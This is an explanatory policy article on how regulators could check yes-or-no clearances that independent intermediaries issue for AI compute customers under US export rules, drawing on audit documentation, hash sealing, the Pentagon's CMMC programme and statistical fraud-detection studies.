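# How regulators can check compliance attestations without seeing the underlying data

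## What a regulator learns from a yes-or-no answer about a compute customer

A compliance attestation is a signed statement that a person, a company or a piece of work meets a stated set of rules. Regulators rely on attestations when they cannot examine the evidence themselves, or when the people concerned would rather they did not. For example, an auditor signs an opinion on a company's accounts, and the securities regulator receives the opinion and the accounts but not the underlying invoices. This reduces disclosure, but it makes the regulator depend on someone whose work it does not see. People in financial audit, pollution control, arms control and defence contracting have spent decades looking for ways to check the attester's work without reopening every file.

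Training a large AI model takes many specialised chips running together in a data centre, and many of the companies that want this much computing power ("compute") rent it. Governments that worry about who trains these models have started to take an interest in the rentals. An official wants to know whether the rules bar a given customer, but may have no wish, and no right, to see that customer's contracts and project plans.

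### Who vets whom, and what they ask

A customer rents compute from a provider, typically a cloud company or a data-centre operator. The regulator is the government agency that sets or enforces the rules about who may rent. An independent intermediary vets the provider's customers, signing a clearance if it finds that a customer meets the rules and refusing if not. The intermediary keeps the customer's file and gives the regulator only a yes or a no.

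Vetting compute customers is called "know your customer", a term from banking, where banks have long had to establish who their clients are before serving them. For compute, the vetter has to go beyond identity papers and find out who signs the contract, who will benefit from the computing, and which company is the ultimate parent at the top of the ownership chain. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds two questions, whether the customer is renting on behalf of somebody else and whether a use that was acceptable at the start has since changed. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to get written statements about intended use, including model training, to forbid resale in the contract, and to keep a running total of the compute that each group of related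 customers holds.

Customers have reasons to dislike handing over the answers. A competitor that knew how many chips a company rents, and when, would have a fair idea of what it is building. Some investors prefer to stay out of public view, and a customer in one country may not want another country's government to have its file, which that government could use for purposes unrelated to chips. Customers also value discretion, so a provider that forwards their files to a regulator gives its rivals a selling point. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may now need information about their customers' customers, which their existing contracts may not entitle them to.

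*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government have compute providers check their customers as banks do, above a compute threshold high enough to cover only the developers of the most capable models. One attraction for Egan and Heim was that a provider can suspend a rental at any time, whereas a seller has no such control over a chip after selling it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) gave providers a wider role as intermediaries between AI developers and the state, in which they would secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. The main argument for having an independent body vet customers instead is that providers earn their revenue from the customers they would be vetting.

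### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The question became practical in the United States with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. An interim final rule binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments on it. This one took effect on 19 November 2026, and its comment period runs to 19 January 2027, according to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

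US controls already kept companies in China from buying the most advanced AI chips. Renting was another matter. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, a company that could not lawfully buy the chips could, or so it appeared, rent time on them in a data centre elsewhere, and data centres grew up in Southeast Asia to meet the demand. The Bureau's announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the closing of that route as the rule's purpose. ("Super Intelligence" is the official American term for AI at present, following an executive order.)

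Under the rule, a seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if the seller knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. A restricted company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A chip's TPP (total processing performance) is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, times the bit length of the operation. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so by the National Law Review's count 758 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, exceed the threshold. Four racks of a newer Nvidia system also exceed it. The AI Diffusion Rule, the 2025 framework that the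 Bureau never enforced and has now rescinded, would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the 12 million threshold.

Law firms differ in how they describe the total that counts towards the licensing threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds together the access that restricted companies receive at one data centre, or across "linked" data centres that work as a unified whole. Katten states the test as compute provided to a restricted company, singular, and recommends tracking each customer group against the threshold. The difference matters to anyone who answers yes or no about one customer at a time. If the combined total counts, ten unrelated Chinese-owned firms with 80 H100s each would put a data centre over the threshold, though none comes near it alone. An intermediary that checked each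 customer separately would clear all ten, and the data centre would still need a licence.

Because the rule looks through to a customer's ultimate parent, a restricted company gains nothing by renting through a subsidiary in Dublin. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points to a passage in the preamble that also extends the rule to customers outside the restricted countries who train models for a restricted company, help to train them, or supply models to one. Such a customer's owners may raise no concern, so to identify it a vetter has to learn what the customer does with the chips and for whom, which is information that customers guard.

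The diligence duty falls first on the chip seller. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability. Under a note to the new section, a seller who claims not to have known must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, and must be able to produce it. If the data centre refuses or is unable to supply enough information to verify compliance, the law presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the matter before going ahead. A data centre that does not provide the information therefore loses its supply of chips, or at least needs a licence application, which the Bureau reviews case by case.

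If a data centre begins to serve restricted companies above the threshold after its chips are delivered, the Bureau treats that change as a transfer that needs its own licence. According to WilmerHale, the operator is liable even if it had no part in importing the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that sellers who ship without a licence have to warn their buyers of this. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

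The National Law Review reads the text as excluding data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country are never exported. Compute used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, is exempt if the supplier reports it. WilmerHale questions whether the Bureau has the legal authority for these rules, since it had supported a bill, still not law, that would have given it power over remote access. The Bureau also maintains that a 2023 control already covered data centres where a restricted company remotely used more than half of the compute. On that view, a vetter who honestly cleared such a customer in 2024, relying on the common reading of the rules, was wrong even then.

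### Where an independent vetter would fit

Currently, the data centre gives customer information to its chip supplier, which passes it to the Bureau on request. This may be worse for a customer than dealing with the government directly, because the supplier has other clients, perhaps including the customer's competitors. With an independent intermediary, the data centre would give its supplier a clearance for each customer without sharing the ownership charts.

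It is unclear whether the Bureau would treat a clearance as "sufficient" information. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes provisions in the rule that let certain chip factories and packaging firms attest to the characteristics of a finished chip. That article mentions no attestation by outsiders about a data centre's customers, and neither do the summaries by Katten and Jones Day. The nearest precedent is probably the rule on chips for China that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued in January, which has an outside laboratory test the chips but leaves the recipient to screen its own customers. The government therefore already accepts third-party testing of hardware, but using an independent intermediary to check customers is still a proposal, and no such scheme appears to be in operation as of early December 2026.

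(The word itself can mislead. When lawyers write that the new rule reaches access "through an intermediary", they mean a reseller or some other go-between who rents compute and passes it on. The intermediary that vets customers on a regulator's behalf rents nothing.)

### Three intermediaries, one answer

Suppose a regulator appoints such a body, and 4,000 customers apply to it in a year. It ought to refuse 80 of them, perhaps because they are hiding an ultimate parent in a restricted country, but the regulator doesn't know which 80. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, and nobody has measured anything like them for compute. The example also assumes that each applicant is either acceptable or not at the moment of the decision, and it leaves out wrongful refusals, where the intermediary turns away a customer with nothing to hide. A real scheme would produce some, and they would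 matter a great deal to those customers.

The body that the regulator has appointed could be any of three kinds.

A careful intermediary checks the ownership chart against company registries, asks who is paying, and follows up on inconsistent answers. Some applicants still fool it with good forgeries or a nominee who keeps claiming to be the real owner. It refuses 72 of the 80 applicants and clears 8.

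A lax intermediary may accept the chart an applicant submits and look up only the names on it, which catches little beyond the clumsy cases. It refuses 40 applicants and clears 40.

A corrupt intermediary uses the same staff and questions as the careful one and differs only in selling clearance to 4 applicants it would otherwise have refused. It refuses 68 and clears 12.

| | Careful | Lax | Corrupt |
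|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Of whom it ought to refuse | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Refusals | 72 | 40 | 68 |
| False clearances | 8 | 40 | 12 |
| All clearances | 3,928 | 3,960 | 3,932 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 50% | 15% |
| Share of clearances that are false | 0.20% | 1.01% | 0.31% |

A clearance carries a reference number, a date, a signature and the word "cleared", and it looks the same whether the intermediary that issued it is careful, lax or corrupt. The regulator learns almost nothing from a single clearance about which kind it is dealing with, because all three clear nearly all their applicants. The careful intermediary clears 98.2%, the lax one 99.0% and the corrupt one 98.3%. If the regulator starts with no idea which kind it has, it gives each a probability of one third. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies each third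 by the matching percentage and rescales the results to add up to one. After one clearance, the probabilities are 33.2% for careful, 33.5% for lax and 33.3% for corrupt.

A refusal shifts the odds more, because refusals are rare. After one "no", the same calculation gives 40% for careful, 22% for lax and 38% for corrupt. That is some evidence against the lax intermediary, but it barely separates the careful one from the corrupt one, which differ in 4 decisions out of 4,000.

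A regulator learns something about a customer from a yes, but how much depends on which intermediary gave it. Before any vetting, an applicant has a 2% chance of being someone the intermediary ought to refuse. Clearance by the careful intermediary lowers that to 0.2%, while clearance by the lax one lowers it only to about 1%. The regulator cannot tell from the certificate how careful the intermediary was. If it still considers the three intermediaries equally likely, the chance is roughly 0.5%, or one customer in 197.

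### Two ways to count the errors

The last two rows of the table measure different things, and people reporting on this kind of work can easily confuse them.

The miss rate is the share of customers deserving refusal whom the intermediary clears. For the careful intermediary, it is 8 out of 80, or 10%. The share of its clearances that are false is 8 out of 3,928, or 0.2%. Both figures are correct, but the second looks good for nearly any intermediary. The lax intermediary, which misses half of the customers it should refuse, could truthfully advertise that 99% of its clearances are right. An office that cleared every applicant without vetting would be right 98% of the time.

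The share of false clearances also depends on who applies. If 800 of the 4,000 applicants are barred customers instead of 80, the careful intermediary still misses 10% of them, refusing 720 and clearing 80. But false clearances now make up 80 of its 3,280 clearances, or 2.4%, which is more than double the lax intermediary's share when only 80 barred customers applied. A regulator who compared only these shares would choose the lax intermediary over the careful one.

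The miss rate measures the intermediary's performance, and the share of false clearances measures the remaining risk among customers now using the data centres. A regulator needs both, but the miss rate is harder to estimate. The regulator can estimate the share of false clearances by closely examining some of the cleared customers. To estimate the miss rate, it also needs to examine the refusals and have some confidence that they were deserved, because an intermediary could make its miss rate look lower than it is by turning away blameless customers.

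Neither percentage measures the damage, which depends on what the customers do with the chips. A single false clearance could cover a cluster well past the 12 million threshold. Bought clearances could also be worse than the others if someone prepared to bribe a vetter has a stronger reason to want the compute. In that case, the corrupt intermediary's 12 might do more harm than the lax one's 40.

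### Deceived, or lying

If a clearance is false, either the customer deceived the intermediary, which then signed in good faith, or the intermediary knew the truth and deceived the regulator. The clearance looks the same in both cases, so the regulator can't tell from the answer alone which happened.

The corrupt intermediary shows why it is hard to tell from a false clearance whether an intermediary lied. Of its 12 false clearances, 4 are lies and 8 are honest mistakes, the same 8 that the careful intermediary makes. If the regulator discovers one of the 12, say because a newspaper reports who really owns the customer, the odds are two to one that the intermediary believed what it signed. An intermediary caught in a lie can point to the forged papers in its other cases and claim that it was deceived here too. The regulator also cannot treat every false clearance as proof of fraud, because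 that would put the careful intermediary out of business within its first year.

Laxness falls between the two. If the 8 applicants who fool the careful intermediary also fool the lax one, that leaves 32 whom ordinary diligence would have caught. The lax intermediary didn't lie about who owned those customers, because it never found out. But if it signed a statement that it had vetted them according to the rules, that statement was false, as it was for thousands of customers who had nothing to hide. A regulator that looks only for barred customers among those cleared will miss nearly all of these false statements, because the lax intermediary's answer was almost always right, though only by luck.

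US export law defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, so a seller who ignores an obvious warning sign cannot plead ignorance. If a future scheme held intermediaries to the same standard, the most careless would count as knowing, which would affect their penalties. But to apply the standard, someone has to establish which documents the intermediary asked for before signing, which answers did not fit, and whether anyone followed them up. Those details are in the intermediary's working file, not in its yes-or-no answer. The PCAOB, the US body that inspects the firms that audit listed companies, examines an auditor's working file to judge whether the auditor did enough work to justify signing.

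## What the attestation must say and what must be kept behind it

If the lax intermediary signs only the word "cleared", the regulator can hardly ever prove it wrong, because nearly all of its applicants had nothing to hide. The word makes no claim about the work. A regulator that wants something to check has to prescribe what goes into a clearance and what the intermediary keeps on file to support it. An invented clearance might read like this:

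> We cleared application 2,317 on 30 July 2027. No company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country owns or controls this customer, and the customer rents compute only for itself. We traced its owners through the company registry of each country involved, confirmed with its bank who pays for the compute, and resolved two conflicting answers. Ruth Halloran, head of vetting

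Unlike a bare "cleared", which can be wrong only about the customer, this version also makes claims about the registries, the bank and the two answers, and an inspector can check each one against the file. Suppose the customer is a legitimate weather-forecasting firm but the file holds no registry extract. The conclusion is right but the statement is false, so the regulator has caught a lax intermediary without having to find a barred customer.

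The attestation should state its criteria because people read the rules differently, as the law firms do with the US threshold. An intermediary that promises only that a customer "meets the rules" can choose its reading after something goes wrong. Written criteria also protect a careful intermediary, which can at least show that it did what it claimed if a regulator later announces a stricter reading, as the Bureau of Industry and Security has with its 2023 control. The attestation should be dated because ownership can change, and a customer that belonged to a Dublin family in July may have a parent company in Shenzhen by October. It should also name the person who signs it, so that the regulator has somebody to question and the signer has a reason to open the file first.

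### A file that a stranger can follow

Financial auditors have had to follow a detailed rule on files since 2004. Under PCAOB's *AS 1215*, whose latest amendments take effect on 15 December 2026, the file must let an experienced auditor with "no previous connection with the engagement" understand what the audit team did, when, how extensively and with what result. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and the dates. The PCAOB's proposal adapted the experienced-auditor test from the documentation standard for US government audits. For compute, the equivalent reader would be someone who can read a Cayman Islands ownership chart and knows roughly what a customer might do with a thousand chips.

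Several of the standard's smaller rules would also work well for vetters. Auditors who inspect a sample of documents must identify them, for instance by cheque number, or by recording that they started at invoice 452 and took every 40th one after it. A vetter would likewise record the registry, the extract number and the date of the search, not just "registry checked". Auditors must keep information that contradicts their conclusion and record how they dealt with it. If someone later doubts that they did the work, their spoken explanation is not enough on its own.

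The rule on contradictory evidence is probably both the most useful against a corrupt intermediary and the easiest to break. A vetter who finds a parent company in Shenzhen and sells the clearance anyway has every reason to leave the finding out of the file. An inspector can notice an odd gap in the file, but needs outside evidence to learn what was omitted.

Auditors must keep the file for seven years. They may add to it but not delete anything, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the PCAOB cut the time for assembling the final file from 45 days after the audit report to 14. Auditors must finish the audit work before the report goes out, so the 14 days are for putting papers in order.

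### How strong a claim the signatory makes

Auditors offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low, then gives a positive opinion, such as that the accounts are fair. For limited assurance, the auditor does much less, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that seem out of line, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a problem. In the United States, a listed company's annual accounts get an audit, which gives reasonable assurance, while its quarterly figures get a review, which gives limited assurance. Neither level provides certainty, and professional standards don't attach a percentage to either.

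Limited assurance lets a lax intermediary look up only the names on the applicant's own chart and truthfully report that nothing came to its attention. Half of the barred customers get through, yet none of the statements is false. A regulator that accepts limited assurance must therefore also prescribe the steps of the check, so that skipping one makes the statement false.

Reasonable assurance for all 4,000 applicants would be expensive, and wasteful for a university group that wants eight chips for a month. A compute regulator could require it above some amount of compute, or wherever the ownership is unclear, and accept limited assurance otherwise. Customers would then have an incentive to split their orders to stay under the threshold, so it has to apply to the total for each group of related customers. The PCAOB makes a similar distinction among stockbrokers. It has one attestation standard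 for "examinations" of brokers that report on their compliance with the rules for safeguarding customers' assets, and another for lighter "reviews" of brokers that claim an exemption from those rules.

### A design on one day, or a practice over months

An attestation can also cover the intermediary's vetting as a whole. The common American format for this is SOC 2, a report in which an independent accountant examines the controls at a service company, such as a cloud provider, against published criteria for security and related matters. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company had suitable controls in place on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether those controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the tests and any failures.

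The lax intermediary could get a clean Type 1 report, because its manual may require one employee to check every ownership chart against the registries and a second to review the result. It would do badly on a Type 2 report, because the accountant would test files from a period such as January to June and find the registry extracts missing. The corrupt intermediary might well pass both, because it followed the manual in 3,996 of 4,000 cases. A regulator should ask for Type 2 reports from any intermediary that has been running long enough, and these should cover consecutive periods without gaps, because an intermediary that knew which months the accountant would test could follow the manual only in those months.

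### A numbered register without names

To check any of this, the regulator needs to know which decisions exist. The register is a list with one numbered entry for each decision, refusals included. It leaves out the customer's name but has enough fields for the regulator to sort the entries by risk. A few invented lines:

| No. | Decided | Answer | Data centre | Chips requested | Ownership | Rents for others | Group code | Vetter |
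|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,316 | 30 July | Cleared | 14 | Under 100 | Listed company | No | G-0911 | V07 |
| 2,317 | 30 July | Cleared | 14 | 1,000 to 5,000 | Private, foreign parent | No | G-1406 | V03 |
| 2,318 | 2 August | Refused | 02 | 500 to 1,000 | Trust or nominee | Unclear | G-1407 | V03 |

Customers with the same ultimate parent share a group code, so the regulator can add up what a corporate group holds without knowing which group it is. Sorting customers by ownership also lets the regulator add up what unrelated restricted companies rent at one data centre. Together they can pass the US threshold even when none comes near it alone, so the register should give exact amounts for customers with restricted owners.

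For everyone else, ranges are safer. If only two or three companies in a country could afford to rent 40,000 chips, an exact figure and a date make the renter easy to identify. Wider ranges protect customers more but make the entries harder to sort, and the regulator and the industry would have to negotiate the widths. The intermediary also describes its own customers in these fields. Someone selling a clearance will enter the buyer as a small listed company, so a regulator that inspected only risky-looking entries would never open that file.

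The regulator can only sample decisions that are on the register. The corrupt intermediary could issue its four sold clearances and leave them off. Its register would then list 3,996 decisions, 3,928 of them clearances, and the regulator could inspect every one without finding a sold clearance. To test whether the register is complete, the regulator has to start from records that the intermediary does not control.

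Compute providers have such records because they bill their customers. Comparing totals achieves little, because some cleared customers never rent anything. If 3,600 of the customers on the register go on to rent, the providers will bill 3,604 customers, including the four buyers, which is still below 3,928. One customer may also hold several accounts, which raises the count for innocent reasons. The regulator should instead ask each provider to list its billed accounts, without names, and give the clearance number for each. Four accounts will then have numbers that do not appear on the register.

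A cleverer intermediary would give its buyers the numbers of cleared customers who never rented. The data centre, date and amount of compute on the account would also have to match the entry for the borrowed number, which is harder but possible. If the provider tells the regulator the first time a customer uses a clearance, and the original customer turns up later, the same number will appear on two accounts.

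Refused applicants never appear in a billing system, so each provider can instead report how many applicants it sent for vetting. The regulator can then compare the total with the number of entries in the register. In the example, the providers sent 4,000 applicants and the register has 3,996 entries.

The provider might leave an account off the list, perhaps because it never sent the customer for vetting. The regulator can test for that by counting chips. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, the listed accounts rent 8,500, and the operator reports another 500 as idle or under repair. That leaves 1,000 unaccounted for, and only 758 are needed to exceed the US threshold.

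### Sealing the file

An intermediary that learns which files the regulator wants may improve them before handing them over, as auditors have done. The Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016) describes an April 2016 PCAOB alert about improper changes to audit files in connection with PCAOB inspections.

A regulator can use a hash to guard against it without holding the files. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a computer file. The widely used SHA-256 formula produces 64 characters, whatever the length of the file. The word "hello" gives a fingerprint beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the file, or to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

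The US defence department gives its contractors a small program for this, which Department of Defense's *Hashing Guide* explains. Applied to application 2,317, the procedure would go like this:

1. The intermediary finishes its vetting and closes the file, which holds, say, 14 documents.
2. It computes a hash of each document and writes a list of the 14 file names with their hashes.
3. It computes a hash of that list.
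4. It sends this last hash to the regulator with the clearance, and the regulator records it beside entry 2,317 and returns a dated receipt.
5. Only after the hashes for the whole period are in does the regulator choose which files to inspect.
6. The inspector computes the hashes again from the documents in front of them and compares the result with the deposit.

If the results match, nobody has changed, added or removed a document since 30 July. If they differ and the intermediary still has its original list, that list shows which document changed. The regulator stores 256,000 characters for all 4,000 decisions, which takes up less space than a phone photograph.

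The defence department collects the file names and every individual hash. A compute regulator should take only the hash of the list, because a file name such as "loan from parent, Shenzhen branch" would disclose much of what the scheme is meant to keep private. If the intermediary later adds something, it can deposit a second hash with a date and a reason, as the audit rule requires for late additions, and leave the first in place. A lost document can't be recovered from its hash, so the rules also need to treat a missing file as a failed one, or the intermediary could deliberately lose any file it expected to fail.

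A match does not show that the documents were true or that the file was complete when the intermediary sealed it. The careful intermediary's 8 false clearances came from good forgeries, and a sealed forgery always passes the test.

Requiring hashes before the files are selected still makes cheating harder. Without hashes, the lax intermediary could wait for a list of 60 files and spend a week filling in the missing searches. If it had to deposit hashes first, it would need to invent searches for thousands of files before knowing which ones anyone would read, which would be about as much work as doing the vetting. The corrupt intermediary is less affected because it needs only four false files, knows which four, and can prepare them before depositing the hashes.

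### How the Pentagon tried it

The US defence department combined most of these elements in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme (CMMC), which covers contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings. Before CMMC, the department relied on bidders' own statements that they met a federal security standard, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). These statements said only that the bidder complied, and the bidder had the most to gain from saying so.

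Under the programme's rule, eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), contractors with the least sensitive information assess themselves against 15 requirements. The middle level has 110 requirements, and the department planned to require a private assessor for many contracts at that level. Government assessors handle the top level, which adds 24 requirements.

The private assessor's job resembles the intermediary's. An accreditation body must approve the assessment firm, which sends at least two certified assessors. A certified assessor from outside the team reviews the quality of the work. Nobody may assess a company they helped prepare in the previous three years. The firm uploads its final report and the certificate to a government database and keeps its working papers for six years. A senior manager at the contractor, called the affirming official, takes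 responsibility for compliance and affirms that it continues.

The contractor keeps the evidence when the assessors leave because the documents may be proprietary, according to Department of Defense guidance. The copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal rules, states that the contractor must store the documents for six years and give the assessor a list of the file names, their hash values and the hashing algorithm used. This list goes into the government database.

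If the accreditation body, an assessor or anyone else who knows the contractor's security raises a doubt, the department can investigate and send its own assessors. Their result overrides the recorded one. Private assessors therefore know that the government may repeat their assessment and that the hashes will show whether the evidence has changed since.

CMMC protects less information than a compute scheme would have to. The department buys from its contractors, so it knows who they are and doesn't need a register without names. It receives the assessors' findings as well as the outcome. Under CMMC, the company being assessed also stores the evidence, whereas the compute intermediary keeps the customer's file itself. Giving both the intermediary and the customer a copy may be useful, since the customer could then show what it had submitted if the intermediary's version looked wrong.

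Most of this has never run at the planned scale. The first phase, based on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. The second, which would have made assessment by private assessors a normal condition of contracts, was due a year later, but the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended it on 13 July 2026. The department may still require self-assessments, with a yearly affirmation, and it carries out some assessments itself. Nobody yet knows how often the hashes would have exposed an altered file.

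The official reason was cost. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, on "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing on 18 November that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessor and any repairs needed to pass. The programme also had only about 100 assessors, and experts interviewed for Host (2026), *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, thought it needed thousands.

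A compute regulator would deal with far fewer customers than the Pentagon has contractors, but it could run into the same shortage if it required the fullest vetting for every customer. This is a strong argument for tying the level of assurance to the amount of compute.

Opinions on the pause follow interests fairly closely. The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The Cyber AB, the programme's accreditation body, would lose most of its purpose without outside assessors. Its *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI* argued that self-attestation had already failed and that nothing could replace third-party verification. It has a point about incentives, but the government can also punish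 false self-assessments. Two contractors agreed in November to pay $13 million over allegations that included inaccurate self-assessments, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

Davies also wants the programme to depend less on assessments made at a single moment. A three-year certificate has the same weakness as a Type 1 report, because the contractor may stop following its procedures a month after the assessors leave.

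The department still accepts outside attestation in some areas. On 3 September, it told contracting officers to remove third-party cybersecurity assessments from their requirements. Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting* summarises a memo issued eleven days later, which ordered officials to set criteria for contractors' business systems and to accept an independent accounting firm's certification against them in place of the department's own review.

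By 27 October, the task force reviewing CMMC had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in force at the November hearing.

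## Looking for warning signs in the answers themselves

Assessors are scarce and expensive, as the Pentagon found, but a regulator with a register can look for warning signs before anyone inspects a file. Suppose it has appointed three intermediaries, and each decides on 4,000 applications a year. One is careful, one lax and one corrupt, but the regulator sees only that they refused 72, 40 and 68 applicants.

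### Comparing refusals

Even equally careful intermediaries would refuse different numbers of customers, because some would happen to get more barred applicants than others. The standard error measures how large such chance differences usually are, and for two small counts it is roughly the square root of their sum. For 72 and 40 that is about 10.6, so the gap of 32 is 3 standard errors. Two equally strict intermediaries with comparable applicants would differ by that much in fewer than one year in 300. The regulator therefore has good reason to ask the intermediary with 40 refusals how it screens applicants.

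With 72 and 68 refusals, the standard error of the difference is 11.8, so the gap of 4 is only 0.3 standard errors. Two honest intermediaries would differ by at least that much in roughly three years out of four. The corrupt intermediary's shortfall would reach 3 standard errors only after each of the two had decided more than 300,000 applications, which would take over 75 years at 4,000 a year. Comparing refusals can therefore expose an intermediary that skimps on everything, but not one that sells an occasional clearance.

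The method has two other gaps. If all three intermediaries were lax, their refusal totals would match and the comparison would not reveal it. A lax intermediary that knew about the comparison could also turn away 32 blameless customers to raise its total to 72.

### When customers choose their vetter

This comparison assumes that the intermediaries get similar applicants. If customers can choose, those with something to hide will go where they expect weaker checks. Say that 160 barred customers apply, 130 to the lax intermediary and 30 to the careful one. The lax one refuses half of its 130, or 65, while the careful one refuses 27 of its 30. The careful intermediary now has fewer refusals, by about 4 standard errors, and a regulator that trusted the comparison would investigate the wrong firm.

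The regulator could limit its comparisons to similar customers, such as private companies with foreign parents that want 1,000 to 5,000 chips. That helps with differences the register records. But the intermediary fills in the register, and a barred customer conceals the fact that makes it different.

Drawing lots solves the problem. Providers would send applications to a central desk, which would assign each at random, so that every intermediary got about 80 barred customers. The numbers would still vary by chance, but the standard error already allows for that. The desk would have to send repeat applications back to the same intermediary and keep known subsidiaries of one group together. Otherwise a group could apply through five companies and use whichever was approved. A customer might also have a fair reason to avoid a particular intermediary, for example because a rival's former lawyer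 works there. It would have to say so before the draw.

Drawing lots for only some applicants would cost the industry less but give weaker evidence. With 400 random applicants each, the careful intermediary would refuse about 7 and the lax one about 4, a gap of about one standard error.

### Donor cars in Mexico City

Statistics have exposed bribery in vetting elsewhere, but only with much more information than a yes or no. Mexico City required an emissions test of every car twice a year, and drivers could choose their test centre. In *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, a draft of her 2015 article, Oliva (2012) studied the 2003 tests of 1.6 million vehicles at 80 centres. A computer read the exhaust gases directly, so technicians could not type in a false reading, but they did type in the car's details. A bribed technician could test a clean "donor car" again and record the result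 under the dirty car's number plate.

Pass rates were of little use for detecting cheating. At the centres with the least evidence of it, 75.9% of cars passed, against 78.6% overall. Oliva instead tested whether one car's readings at a centre helped to predict the next car's, after allowing for the cars' age, make, engine and mileage. Two readings from one car resemble each other more than readings from two different cars do, so using a donor car produces a run of similar readings in one lane, listed under cars of different ages and sizes. She also allowed for readings in neighbouring lanes, in case similar cars tended to arrive together. She found a link between consecutive readings at 63 of the 80 centres.

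Other evidence fits her interpretation. The resemblance was stronger when the second test followed within five minutes, leaving little time to swap cars. At the centres with the most signs of cheating, a car's age predicted its emissions less well, as one would expect if the readings often came from another car. A year earlier, newspaper reporters had taken a dirty car to seven centres and got a certificate from six of them by paying a "tip".

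Oliva needed the exact readings, the lane, the time of each test and a description of each car, all of which the centres' computers sent to the environment ministry. With these she could tell which centres cheated, but not which drivers had paid bribes. To estimate how many had, she used the centres with little cheating to predict how many cars should pass, then modelled drivers' choices between an honest test, a bribe and no test at all. The published version, Oliva (2015), estimates that 9.6% of car owners paid a bribe of about $20. The draft treats this as a minimum, because owners of dirty cars may seek out corrupt centres, which would make the honest centres' pass rates too high to be a fair benchmark.

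### Answer sheets in Chicago

Teachers in Chicago could cheat by changing some of their pupils' answers before the school sent them for marking. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for this in the multiple-choice tests that the city's public schools gave between 1993 and 2000. They combined two signs. The first was a jump in a class's scores followed by a slump the next year, when the pupils had moved on. The second was a strange pattern of answers, such as half of a weak class giving the same correct answers to the last and hardest questions, or pupils missing easy questions but getting difficult ones right.

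In most classes, strange answers had little to do with whether scores jumped and then slumped. But among the classes with the strangest answers, a jump followed by a slump was far more common. Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate that cheating occurred in 4 to 5% of classes a year. When they sorted pupils at random into imaginary classes and repeated the analysis, the excess disappeared.

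To measure how much their method missed, they also altered real answer sheets. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught only 4% of cases. With six answers corrected for half the class, it caught fewer than 60% if the answers were consecutive and only 34% if they were scattered. When they simulated the same gains from good teaching, the method wrongly flagged the class 2% of the time.

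This method also needed detailed data, in this case every pupil's answer to every question and the pupils' scores in the years before and after. Jacob and Levitt left out classes with fewer than ten pupils because the method had little statistical power there. Four sold clearances among 4,000 decisions would be a fainter signal than any cheating they simulated.

### Details that a register could add

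Compute customers don't produce anything like four gas readings or a sheet of answers, but the regulator could add a few details to the register without learning who the customers are.

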